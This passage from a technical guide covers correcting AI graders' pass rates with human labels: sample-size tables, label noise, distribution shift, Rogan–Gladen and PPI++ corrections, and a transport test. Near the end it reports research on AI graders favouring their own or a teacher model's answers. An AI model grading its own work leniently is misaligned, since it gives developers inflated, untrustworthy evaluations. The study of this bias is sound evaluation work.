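For pass-or-fail marks, r² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.375 for the example grader at θ = 0.5. For an interval of ±5 points, s is 0.0255. PPI++ then needs about 240 labels with unlimited grading and about 271 with 1,000 graded outputs. The same approach gives the number of labels for the other methods, here with unlimited grading:

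| Interval | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Mean residual, λ = 1 | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 160 | 73 | 60 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 640 | 292 | 240 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 1,779 | 811 | 667 |

Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labels with this grader, but their figure is for a raw pass rate of 30%. That corresponds to a true rate of zero, where the interval loses its lower half because a pass rate can't be negative. At a true rate of 50%, an interval of that width takes the 640 labels in the table.

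Detecting a difference takes more labels than estimating a rate to the same margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a system is 5 points from a fixed standard, the developer replaces 1.96 with 2.80 in the calculation of s. This roughly doubles the number of labels, to about 490. Comparing two systems on separate inputs would take about 980 labels per system.

The plan depends on θ and r², which the developer has to estimate from a pilot. If the developer knows only the grader's mean squared error (MSE), 1 − MSE/v is a cautious substitute for r² because it is never larger than r². For the example grader, the substitute is 0.2, which raises the planned number of labels from 240 to about 307.

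Chen, Guo and Li tested their formulas in simulations and on three biomedical datasets. The formulas were least reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 labels. Most of the gain from extra unlabelled items came by the time there were 10 to 20 of them for each labelled one. The datasets show how much the savings can vary:

| Quantity to estimate | Best r² | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
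|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of two cell types | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images with melanoma | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

In the first case, an r² of 0.98 suggests a saving of 98%, but the actual saving was 61% because only 500 unlabelled cells had predictions. In the melanoma case, the best model ranked images fairly well (AUROC 0.83), but only 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma. The saving also shrinks when an AI system rarely fails. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 saves 81% of the labels when half of the outputs are bad, but only 25% when 2% are.

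### Errors in the human labels

All of these calculations treat the human label as the truth. If the labels are wrong, a correction moves the estimate towards what the labellers would say.

Suppose human labels are wrong at random 5% of the time and half of the outputs are good. Of the outputs labelled good, 95% are good and 5% are bad. The example grader passes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87% of them, so its Se appears to be 0.87 instead of 0.90. Its Sp appears to be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67 instead of 0.70. The label errors make the grader look worse than it is, but the corrected pass rate is still 50% because equal numbers of good and bad outputs have the wrong label.

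The errors no longer cancel when the developer reuses these figures on a better system. If 90% of its outputs are good, the grader passes 84% of the total, and the formula gives (0.84 + 0.67 − 1)/0.54 = 94%. The same labellers would have passed 86%, so the estimate matches neither the true rate nor the rate from their labels. A new trusted set from this system would give an Sp of about 0.51, even though the grader and the labellers had not changed. This is because, when most outputs are good, a larger share of those labelled bad are good outputs with a wrong label.

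Bias in one direction is harder to detect. Suppose labellers accept one in five bad outputs because the mistakes in them are persuasive. If half of the outputs in a batch are good, the labellers pass 60% of the batch. The example grader's raw pass rate is also 60%, so the average residual is zero. Every correction then gives 60% with an interval that looks valid, although the true rate is 50%.

Having two people label some of the same outputs reveals errors they make independently. If each is independently wrong 5% of the time, they will disagree on 9.5% of the outputs. With three labellers, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if all the labellers make the same mistake, they won't disagree and a majority vote won't correct it. Finding these mistakes takes another method, such as using labellers with more expertise or checking the facts.

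Papers often report too little about their labels for a reader to judge them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences for 20 details of how people had evaluated longer AI-generated texts. The median paper reported seven. Only 46% reported how well the annotators agreed, about half included the annotators' guidelines, and 22% described any step to ensure quality. Mei and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, so these figures overstate how well the papers documented their procedures.

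None of the papers used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The medians were 170 items and three annotators among the papers that reported these numbers. For a pass rate near 50%, 170 labels give an interval of about ±7.5 points. Half of the papers also used AI graders, so a grader's accuracy is often measured against labels of this kind.

### Outputs with more than one defensible label

Qualified raters can disagree about an output without any of them being wrong. Suppose 70% of them would pass each output in a batch. One rating per output gives a pass rate of about 70%, but majority votes from many raters give 100%. Either can serve as the true pass rate, so a developer has to choose one before buying labels. If the goal is to estimate the average share of raters who would pass an output, rating a new output adds more information than rating an old one again. Estimating majority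 verdicts takes several ratings per output.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when raters must pick one answer even though they find several reasonable. Suppose 40 of 100 raters consider a comment toxic, 40 consider it not toxic, and 20 would accept either answer. If those 20 pick "not toxic", the tally is 40 toxic to 60 not toxic. It would be the same if all 60 firmly considered the comment not toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that these forced choices can't reveal which answers the raters would have accepted, even if the raters never make mistakes.

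If raters tend to pick "not toxic" in doubtful cases and a grader picks "toxic", the grader will seem wrong even on items where many raters would have accepted its answer. The residual combines the grader's real mistakes with this difference in handling doubtful cases, so a correction makes the result follow the raters' habit.

In simulations where Guerdan and colleagues used ratings to choose among graders, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice more than any other change they tried. A decision based on one rating differed from the decision of the whole rater population on 30% of items. That figure is probably high for ordinary tasks, because the simulation made every split of opinion equally likely, which produced many near-even splits. Offering "maybe" as an explicit answer made one rating per item as useful as three without it. Rater mistakes distorted the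 estimated share of toxic outputs but had little effect on the choice of grader, because they affected every grader's score.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Graders chosen by how well they agreed with a single answer per item performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen by a method that allowed for several acceptable answers.

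### Separate labels for tuning and for measurement

Developers also use human labels to improve a grader's prompt or to choose a score map. They can't then use the same labels to measure the grader's error fairly, because they chose the prompt or map that best fit those labels, including their chance patterns.

Suppose a developer compares 20 prompts on the same 100 labels, and each prompt truly agrees with humans on 80% of outputs. The standard error of each agreement figure is 4 points. If the prompts' mistakes were independent, the highest score would average about 87%, 7 points above the true rate. Real prompts share many mistakes, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

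The same selection can stop a correction from working. If a developer rewrites the prompt until the grader passes as many trusted outputs as the humans did, the average residual on those outputs is zero and the correction changes nothing, even though the grader may still be several points too lenient on new outputs. Isotonic regression always matches the average of the labels it is fitted to, so it automatically makes the average residual on those labels zero.

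Chen, Guo and Li assume in their formulas that the model making the predictions has not learned from the labelled sample. In their three case studies, they used 25% of the data to train the model, 15% as a pilot for planning, and 60% for evaluation. They kept all images of each patient in one part, so that the model could not benefit from having seen that patient before. A developer should likewise keep all answers to the same question in one part.

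When a program fits the map, every label can serve both purposes through *cross-fitting*, which CJE uses to compute each output's residual from a map fitted without that output's label. Cross-fitting doesn't work when a person revises the prompt after reading all the labelled outputs, so a developer who revises the prompt by hand has to keep some labels unseen. With 250 labels, the developer might use 50 to revise the prompt and keep 200 to measure the final grader.

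Mei and colleagues did this when they used an AI model to extend their survey to more papers. They refined its prompts on 26 papers and measured its accuracy on 125 others. But they reported results only for questions on which its accuracy in those 125 papers exceeded 75%, which is a milder form of selection. A question with a true accuracy of 72% would pass that threshold by chance nearly one time in four.

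## What must stay constant for a correction to carry over

A developer who reuses a correction on a new target, such as next month's outputs or another task, assumes that some property of the grader has stayed the same. Which property matters depends on the correction, so a change that doesn't affect one correction can invalidate another.

### Three kinds of shift

- *Label shift*: the share of good outputs changes, while the grader's error rates on good and on bad outputs stay the same. For example, an update raises the share of acceptable replies from a chatbot from 50% to 80%, and the remaining bad replies contain the same kinds of mistake as before.
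- *Covariate shift*: the mix of items changes, while the chance that a given item is good stays the same. A tutoring service that mostly answered algebra questions starts to receive mostly geometry questions, and teachers judge each kind of answer as they always did.
- *Conditional shift*: the relation between the grader's mark and the human label itself changes, and not just because good outputs have become more or less common. A hospital adopts a new dosing guideline, so physicians now fail replies that follow the old one, but a grader with the old rubric still passes them.

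Whether a change is a covariate shift or a conditional shift can depend on what the developer counts as part of an item. Landesberg and Narayan point out that two systems can answer identical prompts and still need different corrections, because one of them writes in a style that the grader overrates. If an item is only the prompt, the mix of items hasn't changed, so this is a conditional shift. If an item also includes the full text of the answer, the mix has changed, and this may be only a covariate shift.

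### The assumption behind each correction

Lee and colleagues set out what each method takes from the trusted set and therefore needs to be the same in the target:

| Method | What must be the same in source and target |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The true pass rate |
| Rogan–Gladen | The chance of each mark, given the truth (Se and Sp) |
| Mean residual | The average residual |
| Score map | The chance that an output is good, given its score |

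An imperfect grader can't meet the conditions for both Rogan–Gladen and the score map when the true pass rate θ changes. By Bayes' rule, the share of good outputs among the grader's passes is θ · Se / p, where p is the grader's pass rate. If θ rises while Se and Sp stay fixed, that share must rise too, but the score map needs it to stay constant.

The score map must meet the full condition to give correct probabilities for single outputs, but a weaker condition is enough for estimating an average. The error in the average equals the average difference between the human labels and the mapped scores in the target, so the map can be wrong at individual scores as long as the errors cancel.

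### Two transfers in numbers

Suppose the developer learns all three corrections from the example grader (Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.7) on a source where half of the outputs are good. As before, the average residual is −10 points, and the map turns a pass into 0.75 and a fail into 0.125. Each correction is then a straight line in the raw pass rate p:

- Rogan–Gladen: (p − 0.3)/0.6
- mean residual: p − 0.1
- score map: 0.125 + 0.625p

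All three corrections give an estimate of 50% at the source's raw rate of 60%, and they differ only in how much the estimate changes with the raw rate. When the raw rate rises by one point, the Rogan–Gladen estimate rises by 1.67 points, the mean-residual estimate by 1 point and the score map's estimate by 0.625 points.

Suppose that 80% of the outputs in the target are good and the error rates are unchanged. The grader passes 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 78%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%, which is right. The mean residual gives 68% and the score map gives 61%. The raw rate is only 2 points off, so the mean residual and the score map both make the estimate much worse.

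In the other transfer, half of the outputs are still good but Sp falls to 0.5, so the grader now passes half of the bad outputs. The raw rate is 0.45 + 0.25 = 70%. The system has not improved, but every correction counts at least part of the 10-point rise as a gain in quality. Rogan–Gladen magnifies the rise and gives 67%, the mean residual gives 60%, and the score map gives 56%.

| Target | True rate | Raw | Rogan–Gladen | Mean residual | Score map |
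|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More good outputs, same Se and Sp | 80% | 78% | 80% | 68% | 61% |
| Same share of good outputs, lower Sp | 50% | 70% | 67% | 60% | 56% |
| More passes, each mark worth the same | 61% | 78% | 80% | 68% | 61% |

The last row shows a target where the score map still works. The grader passes more outputs, but 75% of its passes and 12.5% of its fails are still good. Se must therefore have risen to about 0.96 and Sp fallen to about 0.50, which makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate 19 points too high. Without new labels, a developer would see the same 78% raw rate in the first and last rows, although the true rates differ by 19 points.

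Under pure label shift, the error of each correction is the part of the change in the true pass rate that it fails to recover. Rogan–Gladen recovers the whole change, the mean residual recovers a share J, and the score map recovers a share r², the squared correlation between the mapped scores and the human labels in the source. In the first transfer, the true rate rose by 30 points, of which the mean residual recovered 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the map recovered 0.375 × 30, or about 11. For pass-or-fail marks, PPI++ with the weight learned in the source gives the same answer as the map. The corrections that are more precise on a random sample therefore recover less of a change in quality.

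### Simulated changes in the share of good outputs

Lee and colleagues' simulation with unrepresentative trusted sets, mentioned in the previous section, was a test of label shift. It used the example grader, 1,000 test items of which half were good, and 200 trusted items, with 10,000 runs at each setting. The settings imply these biases, in points:

| Good items in the trusted set | Raw | Labels alone | Mean residual | Score map | Rogan–Gladen |
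|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +10 | −25 | −10 | −18 | 0 |
| 50% | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | +10 | +25 | +10 | +16 | 0 |

This grader's crossover point is at 75% good items. There, the average residual is zero, so the mean-residual correction doesn't change the raw rate. A developer who saw a residual of zero could easily conclude that the grader had no bias.

The simulation fixes Se and Sp, so the result for Rogan–Gladen follows from the algebra. Landesberg and Narayan's test on Chatbot Arena votes, described earlier, is an independent check with a real grader. In that test, Rogan–Gladen stayed within 0.7 points of the true rate on average. The score map was off by 14 points when the mismatch was about 20, so it recovered only about 30% of the difference.

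Without a mismatch, the score map was more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. If the score map's bias grows by 0.7 points per point of mismatch and Rogan–Gladen's error stays at 0.032, the two methods are equally accurate at a mismatch of about 4 points. A developer would rarely know the target's pass rate that closely in advance.

This check also favoured Rogan–Gladen in one respect. Changing the balance of labels within a single pool of votes changes how many positive and negative pairs the trusted set contains but not what those pairs are like, whereas real changes in quality often alter both.

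### Whether error rates are constant

Lee and colleagues justify assuming constant error rates by noting that developers usually apply the same grader and prompt to the trusted set and the test batch. But the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are averages over the outputs it grades, so they can change when the outputs change, even if the grader and prompt stay the same.

Medicine, where the Rogan–Gladen formula comes from, has long dealt with this problem. A test's sensitivity and specificity can depend on the population as well as the disease, although Ledley and Lusted held in early work on medical reasoning that they depend only on the disease. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons why the population matters: many tests divide a continuous trait at a cut-off, and populations differ in how severe their cases are.

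*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of diagnostic tests. In eight of the 23, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. With two comparisons per meta-analysis at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about two. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, and sensitivity showed no consistent trend. A later analysis of 6,909 studies, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that specificity was lower and sensitivity higher where prevalence was higher.

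Leeflang and colleagues attribute the pattern to mechanisms such as the *patient spectrum* (the mix of mild and severe cases), which affects both prevalence and test accuracy. They don't think prevalence itself changes a test. Errors in the reference diagnosis could add to the pattern, just as random label errors make a grader's Sp appear lower when most outputs are good (see the previous section).

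In grading, the counterpart of case severity is how obvious the mistakes are. Suppose the example grader fails 95% of bad outputs with blatant mistakes but only 45% of those with subtle ones. If the two kinds are equally common, Sp is 0.70. If an improved system stops making most of the blatant mistakes, so that 90% of its bad outputs contain subtle ones, Sp falls to 0.50. This is the drop that made the Rogan–Gladen estimate 17 points too high in the transfer above, and it happens even though the grader, its prompt and the human standard stay the same.

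When a disease is defined by a threshold on a continuous trait, a change in the population can also change a test's sensitivity and specificity. In a hypothetical case from *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, moving the population's average while keeping the threshold fixed changes prevalence and shifts sensitivity and specificity by as much as 30%. For example, a diabetes test designed to screen people without symptoms will have lower specificity and higher sensitivity when doctors use it on patients with symptoms or risk factors.

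The same set-up works for a grader. Suppose the quality of a system's outputs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and humans pass every output above a fixed line. The grader's estimate of quality has a random error (standard deviation 0.66), and its pass line is 0.30 lower than the humans' line. When half of the outputs are good, this grader has Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7. The table shows what happens when the whole curve moves up or down and the developer keeps using the corrections learned when half of the outputs were good.

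| True rate | Se | Sp | Raw | Rogan–Gladen | Mean residual | Score map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 33% | 4% | 23% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.61 | 83% | 88% | 73% | 64% |

Most of a weak system's bad outputs are far below the passing standard and easy to catch, but a larger share of a strong system's are near misses, which the grader tends to pass. Rogan–Gladen therefore exaggerates the difference between the systems. The mean residual understates the difference, but its error is smaller in both directions, and much smaller for the weak system. Rogan–Gladen is thus immune to a changed pass rate if the system produces fewer bad outputs of the same kinds, but not if all its outputs have become a little better.

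Leeflang and colleagues advise clinicians to use prevalence as a guide when looking for studies that match their situation. A developer can likewise prefer a trusted set from a system of similar quality, even if the correction doesn't in theory require similar quality.

When the cause of the variation is visible, the developer can also correct within groups. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating Se and Sp separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate and then combining the results. Suppose Se is 0.9 for both, but Sp is 0.9 on short answers and 0.5 on long ones. In a source with equal numbers of each, the overall Sp is 0.7. In a target where 90% of the answers are long and half of each group is good, the grader passes 50% of the short answers and 70% of the long ones, or 68% overall. The pooled correction gives 63%. Correcting each group separately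 gives the true rate of 50% for both, from (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 for short answers and (0.7 − 0.5)/0.4 for long ones. This widens the interval, because most of the answers now depend on a J of 0.4 and the developer has to estimate error rates for each group.

### When reweighting the source labels is exact

Covariate shift has a more general remedy. If the target contains more long answers than the source, the developer can give the labels on long answers more weight. This is *importance weighting*, and the weight of an item x is

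w(x) = (probability of x in the target) / (probability of x in the source).

Afrin and Shihab state when this is exact. For any score map g and any loss that depends on the mapped score and the label, such as squared error,

average loss in the target = average of w(x) × loss in the source.

The proof takes one step. The average loss in the target is a sum over items of the item's probability in the target times its expected loss. Multiplying and dividing each term by the item's probability in the source turns this into the weighted sum over the source. The step relies on these conditions:

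- The chance that an item is good, given everything about it, is the same in source and target. Otherwise the expected loss for the item would differ.
- Every kind of item in the target also occurs in the source. Otherwise the step divides by zero.
- The score depends only on the item, which must include the random seed if the grader's output varies.

In the earlier example, humans pass 85% of the short outputs that score 0.8 and 65% of the long ones. A score map fitted on equal numbers of each assigns 0.75 to that score. If 20% of the target outputs with that score are short and 80% are long, the correct value is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.69. Weighting the source labels by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for short outputs and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for long ones gives the same average. A score map can therefore fail under covariate shift even when human standards have not changed.

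The residual is also a function of the score and the label, so the same weights fix the mean-residual correction. Weighting loses some precision. If half of the labels have a weight of 0.4 and half a weight of 1.6, 200 labels give about as much precision as 147 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw².

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an item a probability c of coming from the target, that item's weight is c/(1 − c). An item with c = 0.8 counts four times, and one with c = 0.5 counts once.

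Afrin and Shihab tested the weighting on artificial shifts built from the scores of 12 graders, with 30 repetitions each. They fitted Platt scaling on 200 source items and measured the Brier score on 2,000 target items. Under label shift, they replaced the weights with a correction for the changed share of good outputs, which they either estimated from unlabelled scores or took from the known truth.

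| Shift | No correction | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The strong covariate shift was designed to need weighting. Outputs with low scores were good 75% of the time and those with high scores only 25% of the time, a falling pattern that the version of Platt scaling used can't represent. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Weighting shifted the fit toward the low scores that were common in the target. Under the mild shift, the map already fitted well across the whole range of scores, so weighting had nothing to improve.

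To test conditional shift, Afrin and Shihab left the scores unchanged and reversed their relation to the labels. No correction helped, because the unlabelled target data was indistinguishable from the source data. The controlled cases show that the weighting works when its conditions hold, but it brought no gain on the study's real task domains.

### Why unlabelled target data can't replace an assumption

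The failure under conditional shift extends beyond these particular methods. Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibrated scores in the target without assuming something about how the target's labels relate to its items and scores.

Two worlds can have the same source data and the same unlabelled target data but different human pass rates on the target. For example, if every target item is identical and receives the same score, humans could pass it 25% of the time in world A and 75% in world B. A procedure that uses only these data must return the same probability q in both worlds, so its calibration error is |q − 0.25| in A and |q − 0.75| in B. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Choosing q = 0.5 minimizes the larger error, which is then exactly 0.25 in both worlds.

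A larger source or a better grader doesn't change this. Choosing q at random doesn't help either, because the expected distances still add up to at least 0.5. If humans never pass the item in world A and always pass it in world B, the same argument raises the minimum error from 0.25 to 0.5.

A transferred correction can still be right, but it relies on an assumption in place of target labels. In the table of transfers, a raw rate of 78% became 80%, 68% or 61%, depending only on which quantity the developer assumed was constant, and the unlabelled outputs give no reason to prefer any of these figures.

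Even knowing the target's true pass rate would not be enough to confirm a score map. Afrin and Shihab construct a source in which half of the outputs score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. One target is identical to the source. In the other, outputs that score 0.25 are good 75% of the time, and those that score 0.75 are good 25% of the time. The map's average matches the true pass rate of 50% in both targets, so the average residual is zero in both. But the calibration error is 0 in the first target and 0.5 in the second, where a developer who accepted only the high-scoring outputs would be choosing the worse half.

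A developer who can't justify assuming that Se and Sp stay exactly constant may still be able to justify a range for each. Suppose the example grader passes 78% of a new batch, and the developer is willing to assume only that Se is between 0.85 and 0.95 and Sp between 0.6 and 0.8. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a true pass rate between 69% and 89%, before any sampling error. Human labels from the target can narrow that range, but more AI grading can't.

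## Reusing a correction for another graded model or a new grader

Developers most often want to reuse a correction when a new model comes out. They already have human labels for the old model's answers, and they can give the new model the same prompts and use the same grader. But the grader's error rates can still change, because the new model writes differently. If it presents its mistakes more fluently, for example, Sp falls.

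Some evidence suggests that graders respond to surface features of an answer. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three leading models graded the answers of 32 models to 100 tasks. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their scores for single answers had an average correlation of only 0.72. Sharing only a rubric's structure restored 62% of their total agreement. These figures compare graders with one another, so they don't measure how far any grader is from human labels. But if surface features drive the scores, a grader's error rates will change with the writing habits of the model being graded.

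### How a shared correction can reverse a comparison

Suppose the example grader marks two models. Half of model A's answers are good, and the grader has its usual Se of 0.9 and Sp of 0.7 on them. Model B is better, with 55% good answers, and its mistakes are easier to spot, so Sp is 0.8 while Se is still 0.9. The grader passes 60% of A's answers and 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 58.5% of B's. A developer who has labels only for A corrects both models with A's error rates:

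- A: (0.600 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.500
- B: (0.585 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.475

B is 5 points better than A, but its corrected score is 2.5 points lower. Using B's error rates for both models gives 57% for A and 55% for B, which is still the wrong order.

If a Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same grader error rates for two models, the term 1 − Sp cancels and the corrected difference is (p_B − p_A)/J. When J is positive, this has the same sign as the raw difference, so the correction makes the gap look larger but can't fix a ranking that was wrong in the raw marks.

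In this example, a 6.7-point difference in Sp is enough to eliminate B's lead. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, humans would have to find nearly 700 bad answers from each model, which takes around 1,400 labels per model. PPI++ needs only about 980 labels per model to detect the 5-point gap in quality directly, so checking the assumption would take more labels than doing without it.

### Shared error rates on a real benchmark

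Fiedler tested shared error rates on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. The trusted set was a random third of the questions, 430 in mathematics and 239 in biology.

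Mistral Large had different error rates on the two models, especially in biology:

| Subject | Graded model | Se | Sp | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Fiedler then treated Qwen as the existing model with labels and Gemma as a new model without any. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy. The last two columns use labels on Gemma's own answers, and PPI++ uses half as many as Rogan–Gladen.

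| Subject and grader | True | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates | Rogan–Gladen, own | PPI++, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 74% | 78% | 67% | 72% | 74% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 74% | 71% | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 77% | 70% | 24% | 58% | 81% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 77% | 67% | 42% | 57% | 81% |

The borrowed correction was further from the truth than the raw pass rate in all four cases. Fiedler derives its bias for large trusted sets:

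bias = [θ · (change in Se) − (1 − θ) · (change in Sp)] / J,

where θ is the new model's true accuracy, each change is the new model's rate minus the old one's, and J comes from the old model. For Mistral Large in biology, Se was 0.242 lower on Gemma's answers and Sp was 0.047 lower. The formula gives a bias of −46 points, which accounts for most of the 52-point error. Sampling error probably explains much of the rest, since dividing by a J of 0.38 magnifies it. Even with Qwen's own labels, Rogan–Gladen gave Qwen 58% in biology when its true accuracy was 72%.

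The comparisons between the models went wrong in the way the algebra predicts. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's were as follows, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject | True | Raw | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
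| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, the shared correction estimated that the better model was 33 points worse, and its interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Using separate error rates avoided this error, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ did best overall, though its biology interval also narrowly missed the true difference.

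Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with its interval. In biology, the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13, so the developer would have had a warning. In mathematics, it ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident wrong answer. An interval that includes zero therefore does not justify sharing error rates.

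PPI++ does not avoid this problem. To use it without labels on the new model, a developer would start from the old model's human pass rate and add λ times the change in the raw rate. If the error rates are constant, only λ = 1/J recovers the true change, and Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this λ is exactly the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The study covers two small models and four subjects, and its definition of truth may have contributed to the errors. The answer key accepts a correct final letter even if the reasoning is faulty, while the graders judged the reasoning. Both graders failed about a quarter of Gemma's correct biology answers, possibly because Gemma often reached the right letter through faulty reasoning. Even if so, the practical problem remains, because the disagreement between grader and label depended on the model.

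### The transport test

A developer can check a borrowed correction with some labels from the new model. Landesberg and Narayan include such a check, the *transport test*, in CJE, whose score map predicts a label from the grader's score and, optionally, the answer's length. The procedure is:

1. Draw 50 to 200 of the new model's outputs at random and have the trusted humans label them.
2. Subtract the mapped score from the human label on each output to get its residual.
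3. Test whether the average residual differs from zero.
4. If it does, refit the map with labels from the new model, or withhold the model's absolute score.

Landesberg and Narayan fitted a map on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on the four other systems in their benchmark. The two variants of the same model and the larger Llama 3.1 405B all passed. The deliberately unhelpful system failed with an average residual of −0.31, which means the map overrated its answers by 31 points out of 100 on average. That made its absolute score unusable, but it still came last, so its rank was usable.

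The failure was so large that 50 labels would have revealed it. The three passes provide little evidence about a model from another developer, because all three systems are close relatives of the model that supplied the map. GPT-5 also provided the labels in place of humans, as in the rest of that benchmark.

A pass with few labels is weak evidence. If the example grader's score map still holds, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.40, which gives the test this much power at the usual 5% level:

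| Labels on the new model | 95% margin | Chance of detecting a 5-point bias | Chance of detecting a 10-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 15% | 43% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 24% | 72% |
| 200 | ±5 points | 43% | 95% |
| 500 | ±3 points | 81% | over 99% |

Testing several models makes bias harder to detect. With four tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, so Landesberg and Narayan lower the level to 1.25% for each test. With 100 labels, this stricter level reduces the chance of detecting a 10-point bias from 72% to 51%.

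To show that the bias is within 5 points either way, a developer needs the whole interval around the average residual to lie inside that range, which is a stricter requirement than the transport test raising no alarm. Even if the observed average is exactly zero, this takes about 240 labels. PPI++ needs the same number to estimate the new model's pass rate to within 5 points without reusing a correction. The transport test therefore saves labels only for a developer who is content to rule out large failures.

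When the test fails, the developer can still use its labels for a mean-residual correction of the new model's average. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option but prefer refitting the map, because shifting the average doesn't fix the errors at individual scores. A small failure may also have nothing to do with the new model, since a map fitted on 200 labels can be off by about 3 points even on the model whose outputs were labeled.

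The test also misses errors that cancel out. A map that overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10 points passes if the new model writes equal numbers of each. If an update to the model then makes 80% of its answers long, the map overrates it by 6 points. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average residual separately in ten bands of scores, or in known subgroups. With 200 labels, each band has 20, so the average residual in each band is uncertain by about 17 points either way.

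Landesberg and Narayan use a helpful check that needs no labels, which is to flag a new model if more than 5% of its scores fall outside the range of scores in the trusted set. A score map has no information about scores outside that range.

### A model that grades its own answers

Landesberg and Narayan also ran the test on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with true labels from unit tests. They used GPT-4o mini as the grader and learned the map from GPT-4o's code. When GPT-4o mini graded its own code, the average residual was −0.065, a clear failure. They attribute this to the grader's preference for its own work.

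The figures allow a simpler explanation. GPT-4o's code passed the unit tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's passed 80.9%, a difference of 6.5 points. The grader had a J of only about 0.05 on code correctness, so it could barely tell good code from bad. A map based on such a grader assigns nearly the same value to all code, and would overrate any model with an 80.9% pass rate by about 6.5 points. The two systems that passed the test had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, almost the same as the source. The test correctly rejected the transferred score, but the result doesn't establish self-preference.

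Liu, Xu and colleagues do report such a preference in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues describe graders that learned from the evaluations of a stronger "teacher" model and came to prefer that model's answers.

If a model is lenient towards its own mistakes, its specificity (Sp) as a grader is lower on its own answers than on other models' answers, so a correction learned on other models gives it too high a score. A developer can avoid this risk by choosing a grader unrelated to the graded model or by labelling a sample of the grader's own answers.

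### Learning error rates from several labelled models

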